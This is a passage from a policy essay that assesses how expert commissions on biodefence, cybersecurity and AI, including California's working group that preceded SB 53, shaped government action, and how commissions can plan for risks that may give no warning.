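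The panel probably helped to bring this about, since its leaders were well connected and lobbied Congress for years. The idea was not new, as government auditors had already complained that no single plan or person guided the country's biodefence. The panel probably made the existing proposal seem urgent and respectable to both parties, which is how Tama thinks many commissions work.

The blueprint's boldest recommendation was to put the vice-president in charge of biodefence, but the 2018 strategy gave the leading role to the health secretary. President Trump did put Vice-President Mike Pence in charge of the COVID-19 response in February 2020. This is weak evidence of the panel's influence, because the appointment was a temporary emergency measure and a president looking for a senior figure could easily have chosen the vice-president without any panel's advice. Even the published strategy,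 the panel's clearest success, did not prevent serious failures in the American response, so it had a limited effect on the danger it was meant to reduce.

### Two commissions from one defence act

In the defence act for 2019, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which studied cyberattacks. Neither followed a crisis or came from the executive branch, and both had broad mandates, so by all three of Tama's conditions they should have struggled to influence policy.

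In a memo to the AI commission, Tama and Kirchhoff wrote that about half its recommendations would lead to some government action, judging by the record of similar bodies. They also wrote that a commission's own work mattered at least as much as its circumstances. The commission's chair was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Kirchhoff was then leading a project at Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, so he was not entirely independent of the commission he was encouraging.

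The commission sent Congress proposals in batches, and by the time it published its final report in March 2021, Congress had already put a number of them into the defence act for 2021. The final report also called for large subsidies for American chip factories, and in 2022 Congress approved about $50 billion for the industry. But the commission was only one of many influences on that decision. Legislators had introduced bills for such subsidies in 2020, chipmakers lobbied hard for them, and a worldwide chip shortage strengthened the case more than any report did.

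The commission also asked the government to affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The United States restated the principle in 2022, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of such decisions. If the commission's advice led to this, it may be the commission's most valuable result for reducing catastrophic risk. The affirmation was easy to adopt because it was already American policy.

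The commission's expensive and novel proposals did worse. Congress did not raise civilian spending on AI research to anything near the $32 billion a year that the commission wanted by 2026, and it did not create the proposed academy to train technical staff for the government. This resembles the pattern in the American cities, where changing existing messages was much easier than introducing new ones.

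The Solarium Commission published 82 recommendations in March 2020. FDD, which houses the commission's successor, reports that the government had carried out 58% of them, wholly or partly, within two years. Tama's averages are 48% for commissions without a crisis and 71% for those with one. The comparison is rough because FDD is not an independent assessor and counted every recommendation, while Tama counted only the main ones.

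FDD's account of how this happened is still useful. Four members of Congress served on the commission, and one chaired a relevant subcommittee. Four more commissioners came from the executive branch, so agencies could object to a proposal before the commission published it. The staff turned 54 recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft law. They could attach these drafts to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, and 22 provisions went into the bill for 2021. Luck also helped, because COVID-19 disrupted ordinary lobbying just as legislators were looking for material, and the commission's drafts were ready.

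The evidence that the commission caused these changes is better than usual, because Congress adopted provisions that the commission's staff had written. Some of these provisions would probably have become law eventually without the commission. The executive director estimated that about 30% of the recommendations grew out of discussions with outsiders, mostly in industry, so part of the credit belongs to companies that already wanted the changes. A commission on AI that worked this way would need to publish which ideas came from which companies.

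Not all the gains have lasted. FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) found that the share of recommendations fully in force had fallen from 48% to 35% in a year, the first substantial reversal. The report attributes the decline to staff and budget cuts at the government's cybersecurity agency, cuts to diplomacy and science programmes, and a lack of stable leadership. Two weeks earlier, FDD's guide for future commissions had said that three-quarters of the recommendations "have been implemented", a figure that apparently includes partial measures. Comparisons of commissions by adoption rate therefore depend on what each rate counts and when it was measured.

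### California's second attempt

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the most powerful AI models take precautions against catastrophes. He asked a small group of experts to advise on what the state should do instead. Its leaders were the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped write the proposal for an international panel on AI safety.

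The group published a draft in March 2025 and a final report in June. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report dangerous incidents, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders be able to check companies' claims. In July, Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, added transparency requirements to a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

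SB 53 adopted much of the group's advice. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not, however, require independent audits.

Most of these ideas were already in the vetoed bill, which included written safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, so Wiener did not get them from the working group. The group's main effect was probably on Newsom. He could sign a law based on advice he had requested, from experts whom the industry respected, without appearing to reverse himself. Wiener amended his new bill a few weeks after the final report, which suggests that the group also affected the bill's content.

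Newsom might have signed SB 53 without any report, because it was milder than its predecessor and the AI company Anthropic endorsed it, which made signing politically easier. Still, of the five cases, this case best fits two of Tama's conditions, since an executive created the group and gave it a narrow task. It also had the shortest time from report to law. No disaster had prompted the state to act, but the veto partly did, because the governor had publicly promised to return to the problem.

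### Risks without a warning

Commissions are usually advised to be ready for a crisis, when policymakers may return to their reports. For some catastrophic risks, nobody may be left to do so after the first crisis.

How far a commission can rely on a later opportunity depends on how often a risk produces smaller disasters. Suppose that a warning event, bad enough to frighten governments but not to destroy them, has a yearly chance *w*, and the catastrophe itself has a yearly chance *d*. If the two are independent and the chances are small and constant, the probability that a warning comes first is about

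*w* / (*w* + *d*).

If a disease has a 3% yearly chance of causing a serious pandemic and a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophic one, the chance that the serious one comes first is about 91%. For a technology whose failures are as likely to be catastrophic as merely frightening, the chance that a frightening failure comes first is 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a plan written in advance and kept until a crisis is more likely to be useful for pandemics than for a technology whose first failure could be catastrophic.

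A warning can change policy even if nobody dies. In 1992, a group of scientists working for NASA published a plan for finding large asteroids that could hit the Earth. In July 1994, astronomers watched fragments of a comet strike Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth. Congress soon asked NASA for a search programme, and in 1998 the agency set itself the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years. Interest had been growing before the impacts, so the comet was not the only cause, but as with Hart-Rudman, a specific plan was already available. Similar warnings have begun to appear in AI, such as the breach at Hugging Face that the UN's AI panel analysed.

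Politicians may read too much into a warning. New Zealand had prepared for an influenza pandemic, but the one that came was caused by a coronavirus. A commission can help by stating in advance what a given event would and wouldn't show. For example, a small accident with an engineered virus would be good evidence about laboratory safety but poor evidence about terrorism.

Without a crisis, a deadline can sometimes persuade politicians to act. In 1983, a commission under the economist Alan Greenspan helped Reagan and congressional Democrats agree on changes to Social Security, the American state pension, when the programme was about to run short of money. A 2010 commission on the federal deficit faced no such deadline. Tama notes that only 11 of its 18 members backed its proposals, which would have raised taxes and cut spending. Many measures against catastrophic risk look more like the 2010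 case, because no date forces a government to act. Britain addresses this problem by setting deadlines for its carbon budgets in law and requiring the government to respond to the Climate Change Committee's advice.

The illustrative commission could look for existing deadlines, such as annual budgets, treaty reviews and laws that are about to expire. It could write its main recommendations as draft laws for several countries and revise them every year, since a draft from 2026 would be of little use to a minister in 2035. It should also favor adapting what governments already do. A health ministry that rehearses an influenza pandemic every few years could rehearse an engineered one next time, with the same staff and budget. Asking the same ministry for a new agency would probably fail unless some event had alarmed its officials.

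A commission that judged itself by its adoption rate would soon recommend little except small changes to existing programmes, because these are the easiest to get adopted. But some risks may need a new agency. The commission could reasonably devote most of its effort to modest measures that governments might take this year, and keep a few large proposals ready for when they become possible.

The commission could also learn more about its influence than most of these bodies did. Before publishing a report, the staff could ask officials in each country which of the recommended measures they already planned, and seal the answers. Two years later, an outside reviewer could compare them with what the governments had done. If a ministry had already planned a measure, the commission would get little credit for it. If the ministry had rejected the measure and later adopted it, the reviewer could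 ask the officials why, preferably starting with those who had opposed it.
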